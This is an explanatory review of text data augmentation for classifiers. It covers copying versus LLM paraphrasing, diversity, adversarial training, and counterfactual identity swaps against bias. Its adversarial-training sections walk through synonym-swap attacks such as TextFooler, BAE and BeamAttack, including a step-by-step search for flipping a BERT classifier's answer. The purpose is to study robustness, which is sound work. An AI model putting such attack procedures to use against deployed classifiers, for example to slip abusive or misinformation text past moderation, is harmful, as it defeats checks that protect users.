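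This explains much of the large gains reported elsewhere. With 20 film reviews and no augmentation, Piedboeuf and Langlais got 67.5% accuracy from BERT. That is 15 points above the seeds-only score in *Transplant Then Regenerate*, and about what LMTransplant reached with 60 extra texts. The two classifiers differ, so the match may be partly coincidence. The same effect would also explain why Wei and Zou found that more than four variants per seed stopped helping on larger training sets, since those sets already gave the network plenty of updates.

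Piedboeuf and Langlais decided when to stop training using hundreds of labelled validation texts, which someone with 20 labels wouldn't have, so they ran further tests. With no validation data and a random number of training passes between 50 and 150, the average score was 47.9 for seeds alone, 49.6 with copies and 57.2 with three-example GPT-3.5 texts. When they moved all the validation texts into the training set and made four to eight passes, the scores were 75.8 for seeds alone, 77.8 with EDA, 78.6 with copies and 71.6 with GPT-3.5 texts. Someone with a few hundred labelled texts should probably train on all of them for longer before trying anything else.

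### Copies of rare emotions

Those results cover balanced data only. Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025), in *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era*, used copies as a baseline on imbalanced data. They took GoEmotions and added texts only for its five rarest emotions, which had between 75 and 291 examples each. They trained DistilBERT and LaBSE, a multilingual model, and measured macro F1 on those five classes:

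| Added texts | LaBSE | DistilBERT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.211 | 0.174 |
| Copies, three per example | 0.330 | 0.229 |
| Copies, five per example | 0.327 | 0.307 |
| GPT-4 paraphrases, written one at a time | 0.313 | 0.307 |
| New GPT-3.5 texts, five examples in the prompt | 0.326 | 0.309 |
| Back-translation with DeepL, ten languages | 0.377 | 0.387 |

Copying alone raised DistilBERT's score by three quarters. Of the 15 set-ups that used translation or an LLM, only back-translation with DeepL and back-translation with GPT-4 beat the better copy baseline on both classifiers, and seven fell below it on both. The scores for the other 22 or so emotions barely moved. Radliński and colleagues do not report how much scores varied between runs, and the set-ups differ in how many texts they added, so the smaller differences may be noise, though DeepL's lead is large enough to take more seriously.

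Plain copies would probably have done well in Inoshita's benchmark too, since its hardest datasets also come from GoEmotions and both studies used DistilBERT as the classifier. If so, the LLM methods' smaller gains would mean that their texts helped the classifier less than repeats of the originals would have, at least with 5,000 texts and an 8-billion-parameter LLM.

Training on variants sometimes works better than training on repeated copies of the originals. *Text Data Augmentation* (2020) tested both for detecting emails in which a fraudster poses as a business contact. The researchers made about nine variants of each email in the rare classes and, for comparison, repeated each original the same number of times. A convolutional network did much better with the variants than with the copies. A small network of that kind has learned far less about language than BERT, so a synonym could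 give it information that BERT had already learned in pre-training.

### How much diversity helps

The evidence that diversity helps is stronger when there are few seed examples. *Transplant Then Regenerate* measured diversity as the share of three-word sequences that are distinct. On film reviews this was 0.31 for EDA, 0.54 for AugGPT and 0.88 for LMTransplant, compared with 0.99 for the seeds. The six augmentation methods rank in nearly the same order by diversity as by accuracy. This relation does not hold on TREC, where AugGPT had the least diverse texts but the second-highest accuracy.

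With more seeds, new wording helps less, but wrong labels do just as much harm. *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes a trade-off between variety and label accuracy. Sampling an LLM at a higher temperature varies the text but can make its labels less accurate, while texts that are too alike encourage overfitting. Published averages may not show which problem affected the results. In Piedboeuf and Langlais's tests on ironic tweets, GPT-3.5's new texts mostly lowered the scores, which they attribute to the texts sounding unlike Twitter. Wrong labels may also have contributed, since one of their example texts for the non-ironic class appears to be a sarcastic remark about a phone running out of power during an important call.

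For sentiment, researchers at Harbin Institute of Technology treated the preservation of meaning and diversity as the two properties that decide whether augmentation works. In *Data augmentation for sentiment classification with semantic preservation and diversity* (2023), they studied synonym replacement and random deletion, and recommended three changes to such methods:

- Make new variants during training instead of storing a fixed set beforehand.
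- Take a word's importance into account when choosing which words to edit.
- Filter the variants according to what the classifier currently predicts.

Making variants during training limits the damage from label flips, since the classifier doesn't see the same wrong example in every pass. The importance rule needs more caution. The original version uses TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one text and rare in the others. "Not" gets a low score because it appears in many reviews, so a program that preferred to delete low-scoring words would be likely to delete it unless someone made an exception.

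"Diversity" can also mean different things. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), intent classifiers trained only on synthetic texts reached 86–93% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on human-annotated data. The usual advice is to vary the topics, but the researchers credit variety of style, which they argue keeps classifiers from learning shortcuts. This is consistent with Inoshita's data, in which Llama's paraphrases added new words but tended towards one medium length whatever the dataset, so they varied less in form than the Reddit comments they came from.

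### Texts from another source

All of these scores come from test sets drawn from the same source as the seeds. A classifier in use usually meets texts from somewhere else, and augmentation may help more there. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, trained RoBERTa-large on film reviews from IMDb and tested it on restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp, single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), food reviews and tweets. Besides EDA and AugGPT, they included SSMBA, which corrupts a text and has a model like BERT reconstruct it. Average accuracy over three runs, in per cent, was:

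| Training data | IMDb (same source) | Yelp | SST-2 | Food reviews | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original reviews only | 94.1 | 94.9 | 79.4 | 95.2 | 73.0 |
| With EDA | 93.6 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 81.2 |
| With SSMBA | 93.6 | 95.9 | 89.4 | 96.1 | 78.8 |
| With AugGPT | 93.4 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 94.2 | 78.7 |

All three methods look slightly harmful on the IMDb test set, but they gained 6 to 11 points on SST-2 and tweets, where the plain classifier did badly. EDA did about as well as the LLM rephrasing, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on fluent text. Random edits may act as regularisation, discouraging the classifier from relying on a few cues that work only on IMDb. Part of the benefit also seems to be available without new texts, since a different training objective that pulls the vectors of same-class reviews together raised SST-2 accuracy to 86.2% on the original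 reviews alone. Bae and colleagues did not include copies of the original reviews as a control, so extra training updates could account for some of the gain here too.

The gains did not carry over to sexism detection. On statements about women at work from another source, accuracy was 81.0% without augmentation, 81.6% with EDA, 79.4% with SSMBA and 78.8% with AugGPT. Another test set contained sexist sentences that people had rewritten just enough to make them acceptable. Accuracy on it fell from 49.2% without augmentation to 37.7% with EDA, 29.2% with AugGPT and 25.6% with SSMBA. The augmented training data had taught the classifier that a lightly edited sentence keeps its label, but in this test set the small edits changed the label.

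## Adversarial examples as training data

Adversarial training is a form of augmentation that aims to make a classifier robust, so that it keeps its answer when someone edits a text without changing the correct label. A program searches for edits that change the classifier's answer and gives each edited text the label of the original text. The classifier is then trained on the edited texts. Copying the label is riskier here than in ordinary augmentation, because the program selects edits that change the classifier's answer, and some of those also change the correct label.

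### From attack to training example

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, use synonym swaps. For a film review labelled "positive", their search works roughly as follows:

1. The program lists the allowed synonyms of each word. It may replace at most 10% of the words.
2. It hides one word at a time and records how far the classifier's probability for "positive" falls. A large fall marks an important word.
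3. It tries the synonyms of an important word and continues from the version with the lowest probability.
4. It repeats this until the classifier answers "negative" or the program has used up its budget of 1,000 calls to the classifier. If one line of swaps leads nowhere, it goes back to an earlier version.

The search can't try everything, because an IMDb review of average length has about 2 × 10⁶⁴ allowed versions.

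A classifier can be trained on the results offline or online. In offline training, the program attacks a finished classifier once, adds the edited texts to the training set with their original labels, and trains a new classifier. In online training, it attacks the current classifier at every step, and the new attacks make up half of each batch. Online training takes far more computation, but its examples continue to target the classifier's weaknesses as they change.

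### The selection effect

An edit can change a classifier's prediction because the classifier is fragile or because the edit changed the correct label. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, includes an example of the second kind. One attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier switched from negative to positive. This counts as a successful attack, so adversarial training would store the new sentence with its original negative label.

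Let f be the flip rate among all the edits a program might make. Let a be the chance that the classifier changes its answer when the correct label has changed, and b the chance that it does so when the label has not. By Bayes' rule, the flip rate among successful attacks is

fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

Suppose 3% of edits change the correct label, and the classifier changes its prediction on 80% of those edits and 5% of the rest. Then 33% of successful attacks have changed the correct label, eleven times the rate among all edits. If the classifier is more robust and changes its prediction on only 1% of label-preserving edits, the share rises to 71%, so the share grows as the classifier improves. In a real search it is probably higher than this calculation gives, because the search concentrates on the words that matter most to the classifier, which are often the ones that decide the correct label.

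In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a program to change a word or two of sentences from a film-review test set, without having to preserve their meaning. For each sentence, the program searched for a version in which replacing a word with a synonym, such as "film" with "movie", changed the classifier's answer. Annotators then labelled the sentiment of 100 original sentences and their 100 "vulnerable" versions, before and after the synonym replacement, with three judgements per text. The sentiment stayed the same after the replacement for 85% of the originals and 71% of the vulnerable versions.

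If the two samples are treated as independent, the 14-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. The 85% is probably lower than it would be for synonym swaps chosen at random, because for each sentence the program had already picked the synonym pair whose two words the classifier scored most differently, such as "bad" and "unhealthy". Zhang and colleagues conclude that synonym swaps preserve the label of most examples, which is true of both groups. But if 29% of a set of training examples changed sentiment and kept their old labels, the label noise would be severe.

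### Human ratings of attacked texts

The papers that introduced the best-known attacks reported more favorable results. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, cite two of them as evidence that attacked texts usually keep their meaning and label. But the papers behind TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE used only two to six human raters each, according to Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*. TextFooler takes its substitutes from counter-fitted word vectors, PWWS takes them from WordNet, and the other two use BERT to predict words that fit the context.

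Two later studies tested all four attacks with many more raters. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) collected 100 swaps per attack from news items and Yelp reviews. Five people saw each swap with the surrounding words and rated how well it preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was below the midpoint of 4 for every attack, ranging from 3.47 for TextFooler down to 1.85 for BAE.

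Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about the label instead. They recruited 378 people, who saw short film and business reviews one at a time, some attacked and some unedited, and marked each as positive or negative. The last column of the table applies the formula used earlier for LLM judges, with human readers in place of the judge:

| Attack | Swaps rated above 5 for keeping the meaning | Texts that readers gave the original label | Estimated flip rate |
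| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 4% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 18% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 23% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 43% |
| None (unedited texts) | – | 88.8% | – |

Both studies rank the attacks in the same order, but they give very different impressions of how bad the attacks are. Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96–99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning, counting an attack as valid only if every swap in it is valid. If 24% of swaps are valid and an attack makes three, the chance that all three are valid is 0.24³, or about 1%. This estimate treats the swaps as independent, and it is about meaning rather than labels. A review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly positive, which is presumably why readers gave TextFooler's texts the original label nearly as often as they did unedited ones.

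The label column is the relevant one for adversarial training on sentiment, and its values vary widely between attacks. Across the nine attacks that Dyrmishi and colleagues tested, readers gave the original label to 71.9% of the texts. For four attacks, this rate did not differ significantly from the rate for unedited texts, while for two, BAE and another that relies on a masked language model, it was little better than guessing. The flip rates in the table also include some texts that were too garbled to label, because readers who guess will be wrong half the time.

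How often attacked texts keep their label also depends on the task. Asthana and colleagues had five people rate each of 5,581 attacked texts on a five-point scale. About 81% of abusive comments kept their label, compared with only 48–52% of texts from sentiment datasets. An abusive comment may contain several insults, so replacing one leaves the rest. The sentiment figures are also lower than those of Dyrmishi and colleagues, partly because Asthana and colleagues counted a text as having lost its label if its median rating was neutral.

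Newer attacks still have this problem. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extended an attack that fills gaps with a masked language model so that it can also delete words. On fact-checking texts it fooled a RoBERTa classifier every time, with an average automatic similarity score of 0.84 out of 1. Human judges decided that only 7% of a sample kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. Nearly all of these texts were attacks on a RoBERTa model that had already been adversarially trained. That fits the calculation above, since when a classifier resists harmless edits, the edits that still fool it are mostly harmful.

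Fazla and colleagues blame the masked language model for the changes of meaning, because it can propose antonyms, and suspect that the deletions caused much of the nonsense. Attack designers still tend to rely on automatic measures. *LBA* (2026), which describes an attack in which the attacker sees only the classifier's final answer, defines a high-quality adversarial text by its fluency and similarity to the original. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that swaps guided by a masked language model still succeed and are much more readable than swaps guided by the target model's gradients, which makes any change of label harder to notice.

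### Stricter rules for swaps

A program can reject doubtful swaps during the search. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) used human judgments to set the limits. They first showed people original and attacked passages side by side, with the changes highlighted, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether the changes preserved the meaning. They collected ten ratings for each of 100 attacks per dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and an attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed. They avoided asking whether the passages were "similar", because people tend to call two long texts similar if they differ by only a few words.

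They then looked for the similarity thresholds at which raters, on average, agreed. These were 0.9 between a word and its substitute, compared with TextFooler's 0.5, and 0.98 between whole passages. They reran TextFooler's search with these thresholds and an added grammar checker. Ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, and the attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

The word threshold had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate back to 53–87%, while removing the passage threshold raised it only to 23–45%. One attack that passed all the rules changed "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive. The edited sentence is still negative, so this is a real classifier error and the kind of example that adversarial training needs.

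Hauser and colleagues think that these thresholds are too strict, since their raters accepted some swaps with lower scores. They also found a more easily fixed fault in TextFooler, which compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so the text can drift a little with every swap. Comparing with the original cut TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 25% on news items and from 90% to 49% on Yelp reviews, with the thresholds unchanged.

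Ivgi and Berant also set stricter rules for word swaps. They noticed that TextFooler had replaced "compelling" with "unconvincing" in a sentence praising a film as a character study. Their program rejects a swap if it changes the word's part of speech, if it raises the text's perplexity (how unpredictable it is to the language model GPT-2) by more than 25%, or if it changes the meaning too much, as measured by a sentence encoder. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, it also doesn't replace any noun, verb or adjective that appears in the question.

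To check the result, they asked 25 graduate students in language processing to label 250 texts in three versions: the original, one with random allowed swaps, and one that the search had chosen to fool the classifier. Two students labelled each version, and no student saw more than one version of a text. They chose the correct label this often, in per cent:

| Dataset | Original | Random swaps | Searched swaps |
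| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDb reviews | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| BoolQ questions | 89.0 | 91.5 | 83.5 |
| SST-2 film-review sentences | 97.0 | 96.0 | 94.4 |

The random swaps did almost no damage. The searched swaps came from the same set of allowed edits but scored lower on all three datasets, so a selection effect remains, though it is small on sentiment. Because the students were experts and the rules were narrow, these results show what careful design can achieve but are weak evidence about attacks in general.

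### What adversarial training gains

The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that an attack can't turn into errors. Ivgi and Berant attacked each test text in two ways and counted it as robust only if both failed. A longer search might break more texts, so the figures are upper limits. They used BERT for the sentiment datasets and the larger RoBERTa for BoolQ:

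| Training | SST-2 | IMDb | BoolQ | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 80.5 | 41.2 | 50.0 | 1× |
| With 12 random variants per text | 84.2 | 60.1 | 63.0 | 6–13× |
| Offline attacks | 84.6 | 54.3 | 62.3 | 5–63× |
| Online attacks | 85.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 | 21–271× |

Online training closed much of the gap between robust and ordinary accuracy, while accuracy on unedited texts stayed about the same or rose by up to 2 points. Random variants did about as well as offline attacks and needed much less computing on the longer texts. They also have an advantage on the label check, because random swaps involve no selection.

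Hauser and colleagues reached a similar result with BERT by replacing words that mattered to the classifier with random neighbours from the counter-fitted vectors during training. This cut TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 52% on news items and from 90% to 30% on Yelp. Ordinary offline adversarial training lowered the rate to 56% on news but did not lower it on Yelp (95%), and it took six to eight times as long. Attacking the classifier throughout training gave the best result on news, 35%, but took 160 hours instead of under six and lowered accuracy on unattacked text from 94.6% to 92.8%.

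Morris and colleagues attacked 9,595 film-review sentences and trained BERT on the originals plus the successful attacks. TextFooler's usual rules produced 7,382 successful attacks, and training with them lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences. The strict rules produced only 825, and accuracy rose slightly. Neither set significantly improved BERT's average robustness over five runs, and results varied a good deal between runs. Morris and colleagues suggest that an earlier report of a gain may have relied on a single lucky run.

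The awkward wording of TextFooler's texts, which made up 43% of the training set, may have lowered accuracy more than wrong labels did. If TextFooler's flip rate here was near the 4% estimated above, the attack made fewer than 2% of the training labels wrong.

Robust accuracy is also a flawed measure when an attack changes a text's true label, because a classifier that correctly changes its answer counts as fooled and one that keeps its original answer counts as robust.

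### Two opposite errors

Chen and colleagues call an edited example "fickle" if the classifier changes its answer although the correct label is the same, and "obstinate" if the classifier keeps its answer although the correct label has changed. One of their obstinate examples comes from a task of deciding whether two questions are duplicates. Changing "the difference" to "the sameness" in a question about analog and digital systems meant that the two questions were no longer duplicates, but BERT still classified them as duplicates with 97.6% confidence.

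Adversarial training usually targets only fickle errors. It teaches the classifier to ignore small edits, and the classifier can learn to ignore even those that change the correct label. Ordinary augmentation had the same effect in the test on rewritten sexist sentences at the end of the previous section. Mislabelled adversarial examples make the problem worse, because each one directly trains the classifier to give an obstinate answer.

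Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and on question pairs from Quora. A synonym attack succeeded if it changed the classifier's answer. An antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. They trained BERT in four ways. The method called SAFER swaps in random synonyms throughout training, while A2T is a more conventional form of adversarial training. Attack success rates, in per cent, were:

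| Training | MNLI, synonyms | MNLI, antonyms | Quora, synonyms | Quora, antonyms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 36.6 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| A2T | 21.7 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| SAFER | 10.6 | 63.3 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| Balanced | 25.7 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

SAFER gave by far the best protection against synonyms, but it made BERT 5 to 6 points worse on antonyms and raised the antonym attack's success rate by 11 points with RoBERTa on MNLI. The A2T results hardly support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that standard adversarial training may increase obstinacy. With A2T, BERT improved on synonyms and did no worse on antonyms, and the antonym attack's success rate against RoBERTa rose by only 1 to 2 points. The harm seems to depend on how strongly the training pushes the classifier to ignore edits.

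The source of the synonyms may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues describe their synonym lists as close neighbours in GloVe, where opposites often have similar vectors. If they used the vectors without counter-fitting, SAFER sometimes trained BERT to make the same prediction when a word was replaced with its antonym.

When the attack instead added or removed a negation, as in "I can do it" and "I can't do it", the trade-off appeared on the Quora pairs but not on MNLI. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), robust models are less sensitive to variations in the input, so they capture fewer of the fine distinctions needed for the highest accuracy, and defending against one class of attacks sometimes increases vulnerability to others.

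### Balanced adversarial training

Chen and colleagues' remedy trains on both kinds of edit at once. For each seed x, the program makes a synonym version x_s and an antonym version x_a. The better of their two methods adds this term to the ordinary training loss:

max(0, d(x, x_s) + m − d(x, x_a))

Here d is the distance between two texts in the classifier's internal representation, and m is a margin. The term reaches zero only when the antonym version is at least m farther from the seed than the synonym version. Training therefore pulls the synonym version towards the seed and pushes the antonym version away. The term assumes that the label of x_a has changed, but doesn't require the new label.

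Compared with ordinary training, the balanced method cut the antonym attack's success rate by 23 points on MNLI and 29 on Quora. It also cut the synonym attack's success rate, though by much less than SAFER did. Accuracy on unattacked examples stayed within a point of ordinary training's.

The assumption about x_a restricts where the method works. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that calls the weather great and then proposes going out. Changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether the sentence entails a call for outdoor activities, which depends on its second half. They therefore chose tasks where one antonym is likely to change the label, and they left the neutral MNLI pairs and the Quora pairs that were already different out of the antonym test. Training and testing also used the same kind of antonym swap, so part of the gain may be specific to that edit. Pairing label-preserving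 edits with label-changing ones is still a sound idea, and it is closely related to using label-changing edits against spurious correlations.

### Examples that people write or check

People can instead check the labels of adversarial examples before training models on them. Asthana and colleagues describe two such projects. Adversarial GLUE contains 5,000 human-verified attacks, made by applying 14 automatic methods to a standard set of language-understanding tasks. Dynabench, a platform for testing and training models, uses adversarial examples that people write.

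In Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a natural language inference dataset, a writer receives a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and tries to write a second sentence that fits the label but that the current model misclassifies. If the model gets it wrong, other people check whether the writer's label is right. Besides swapping words, the writer can use anything the model handles poorly, such as arithmetic or an indirect hint.

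The checking step is essential, because selecting sentences that the model appears to get wrong also selects sentences that people have mislabelled. Suppose writers give the wrong label to 2% of their sentences, and the model disagrees with 90% of those labels and with 20% of the correct ones. About 8% of the sentences that appear to fool the model then have the wrong label. Checking is also expensive, which limits the size of such datasets. Asthana and colleagues generated 1.5 million attacks automatically and had people rate fewer than 0.4% of them.

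## Counterfactual and LLM-written examples against bias

Adversarial training targets whatever fools a classifier. When developers already know what a model gets wrong, they can write examples to address that fault. They usually use counterfactual examples, which are texts edited as little as possible to change one chosen attribute.

Whether an edit should preserve the label depends on the bias it is meant to correct. If a toxicity classifier wrongly flags comments that contain the word "gay", a developer can copy harmless comments, replace the groups they mention with other groups, and keep the label "not toxic". If an entailment classifier treats "nobody" as a sign of contradiction, the developer needs sentence pairs that contain "nobody" and have a different correct label, so the edit must change the label.

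### Swapping identity words

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. Words such as "gay" are common in comments labelled toxic, so the classifier had learned a spurious correlation between those words and toxicity.

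To make a counterfactual, a program finds a word from a list of identity terms and replaces it with another term from the list. Garg and colleagues used 50 terms, 35 of them in training, and 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They compared three remedies:

- **Augmentation:** add the swapped comments to the training set with their original labels.
- **Blindness:** replace every identity term with the same placeholder.
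- **Logit pairing:** add λ · |g(x) − g(x′)| to the training loss, where g is the classifier's raw score, x is a comment and x′ is its swapped version.

They measured the gap, which is the average difference in predicted toxicity between a comment and its swapped versions. The first two columns below give the gap on harmless comments from another forum, and the last two give the predicted toxicity of single sentences:

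| Remedy | Gap, terms used in training | Gap, other terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Blindness | 0 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Augmentation barely narrowed the gap, and on harmless sentences built from templates the gap widened from 0.180 to 0.226. Augmentation trains the classifier towards the right label for each copy separately, whereas logit pairing directly penalises differences between the classifier's outputs for the copies. None of the remedies helped much with terms outside the training list, and none of them much changed the classifier's overall ability to rank toxic comments above harmless ones.

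### Pairs that deserve different labels

All three remedies assume that swapping the group mentioned in a text leaves the correct label unchanged. Garg and colleagues call the exceptions asymmetric counterfactuals. "That's so gay" uses the word as an insult but "That's so straight" doesn't, so copying the label "toxic" to the second sentence would be wrong. A harmless comment that mentions "black power" can become toxic when the program changes the phrase to "white power".

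Garg and colleagues expected fewer such cases among harmless comments, because a stereotype about one group usually makes no sense when applied to the others, so they tried applying logit pairing to harmless comments only. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, although many of those pairs should get different scores. This was apparently because the classifier had learned nearly identical vectors for all the identity words and could no longer tell them apart in any comment.

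Garg and colleagues also looked at the 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught and the one with the strongest logit pairing missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of them, about a third, had asymmetric counterfactuals, meaning that the identity of the group matters to the label. Logit pairing caught 20 comments that the ordinary classifier missed, none of them asymmetric. They did not relabel a sample of swapped comments, so it is unknown how often a swap changes the correct label.

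Longer lists of identity terms bring in more doubtful swaps. *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods* (Wadhwa, Bhambhani et al., 2022) starts with ten pairs such as "man" and "woman" and uses GloVe neighbours to find more. Its examples of possible additions include "guy" and "wife", "boy" and "person", and "trump" and "obama". Replacing "guy" with "wife" changes the gender but also implies marriage, and a comment about one president may be false or absurd when applied to another.

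Across toxic and harmless comments combined, the gap was 0.0084 without augmentation, 0.0086 after augmentation with the ten original pairs, and 0.0045 after augmentation with the longer list. However, Wadhwa and colleagues also used the longer list to make the test swaps, which favours the classifier trained on it. Logit pairing with the longer list cut the gap to 0.0008, but the classifier's detection rate for toxic comments fell from 82.7% to 73.3%.

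*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) also warns that incomplete word lists may introduce new spurious correlations. If a program balances "he" and "she" but skips "actor" and "actress", those two words keep their original correlation with the label, and the classifier can rely on them instead.

### Implausible swaps and LGSA

Some swaps produce sentences that hardly anyone would write. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (Karri and Mallireddy, 2025) gives the example of an obstetrician advising a pregnant woman. After a pronoun swap, the advice becomes "he should avoid heavy lifting during the third trimester". A sentence about a woman's menopause would have the same problem. Trans men can experience both, but a program that swaps every pronoun makes such sentences as common as the originals. A label such as "medical advice" would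 still be correct, but the text would not resemble real data.

Imperfect swaps can still be useful. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023) tested this on simulated examples, each a list of numbers, some of which depended on the label and the rest on an unrelated attribute. A perfect counterfactual fully changed the attribute's numbers to match another value of the attribute, and a corrupted one changed them by a random part of that amount. Corruption did more harm when the spurious correlation was strong, but reweighting, which changes how much each existing example counts, worked better than the counterfactuals only when corruption was severe. All the simulated labels were correct, so the simulation doesn't show how much harm asymmetric pairs do.

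LGSA prompts GPT-4 to write the swapped sentence with the same meaning and label, and without stereotypes or new facts. Automatic checks then reject candidates that have the wrong attribute, the wrong label or toxic language, and people read about 5% of those that pass.

The results are more natural, but some edits change more than gender. A bride whose bridesmaids help her zip up her wedding dress becomes a groom whose groomsmen help him fasten his tie, which is plausible, but a label for the type of clothing would now be wrong. In the obstetrician sentence, GPT-4 avoided the absurdity by keeping the patient female and removing the doctor's gender.

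Karri and Mallireddy tested the method on a very easy task, which was to detect whether a short sentence mentions "cash". They trained a logistic regression on weighted word counts. Accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Training data | Overall | Male sentences | Female sentences | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original sentences | 96.7 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 7.2 |
| With simple word swaps | 95.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 0.7 |
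| With LGSA | 99.1 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 1.9 |

LGSA had the highest accuracy, but simple swaps had the smaller gap. A text search for one word would score 100% on this task, and the prompt told GPT-4 to keep that word, so the test could hardly reveal a label flip. According to the paper's method section, the test set was fixed before augmentation, but the description of the experiment seems to have each finished dataset split into training and test parts. If so, rewrites of the same sentence could appear in both parts and raise the score. The table also gives no variation between runs, so the results are weak evidence that an LLM swaps identities better than a word list does.

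### Context-CDA

Researchers also use swapped sentences to reduce bias in language models themselves. The training text then has no class labels, so an unnatural sentence does its damage by teaching the model unnatural language. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, try to prevent this with a method called Context-CDA, where CDA stands for counterfactual data augmentation. It works as follows:

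1. A program swaps the gendered words in sentences from news commentary.
2. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters rewrites each swapped sentence with more context.
3. The program samples several rephrasings of each result, groups those that entail one another, and measures how widely the small model's probability is spread over the groups. This measure is called semantic entropy, and it is high when the meaning is uncertain.
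4. The program drops the 30% of texts with the highest semantic entropy.
5. The small model trains on the rest.

Parihar and colleagues tested five small models and compared two of them, BERT and GPT-2, with other methods. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs both measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that goes against the stereotype, so 50 means no preference. The language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one. A combined score multiplies the language score by min(s, 100 − s) / 50, where s is the StereoSet score:

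| Model and training | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Language score | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, unchanged | 60.0 | 58.0 | 79.9 | 64.0 |
| BERT, plain swaps | 58.6 | 55.0 | 68.4 | 56.7 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.8 | 53.4 | 78.7 | 66.5 |
| GPT-2, unchanged | 63.2 | 51.5 | 77.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-2, plain swaps | 57.3 | 50.0 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.1 | 50.8 | 75.3 | 66.0 |

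Context-CDA's clearest benefit is that it preserves language ability. Plain swaps lowered BERT's language score by 11 points, while Context-CDA lowered it by about one and left slightly less bias. The paper concludes that Context-CDA beats plain swaps on every bias measure of this kind, but on CrowS-Pairs plain swaps brought GPT-2 closer to 50. The two methods did about equally well in tests of bias on practical tasks, such as recognising occupations from biographies.

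SelfDebias, which changes how a model chooses words without retraining it, had higher combined scores than Context-CDA on both models (68.5 on BERT and 73.2 on GPT-2). Those figures may come from a different set-up, because all three rival methods for GPT-2 have language scores of 87 to 91, far above the unchanged GPT-2's score in the same table.

It isn't clear how much the filter contributed, because Parihar and colleagues compared dropping 20%, 30% and 40% of the texts but didn't test keeping them all. The rewriting alone may explain the gain. Semantic entropy also doesn't check whether the gender changed or whether Llama's added context contains stereotypes. Parihar and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove useful complex examples, a risk it shares with the confidence filters described earlier.

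### Edits that must change the label

In natural language inference, spurious correlations often come from how people wrote the examples. Someone who needs a sentence that contradicts "A boy in a large pool" can write "Nobody is in a pool". A classifier trained on many such pairs learns to predict contradiction from the word "nobody" and can ignore the other sentence.

In 2020, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton published an influential remedy for bias. They asked people to make the smallest edit that would change an example's correct label, and stored the result with the new label. The original and edited examples share most of their words, so those words can't be the reason the labels differ. In theory, the classifier then has to learn from the words that changed.

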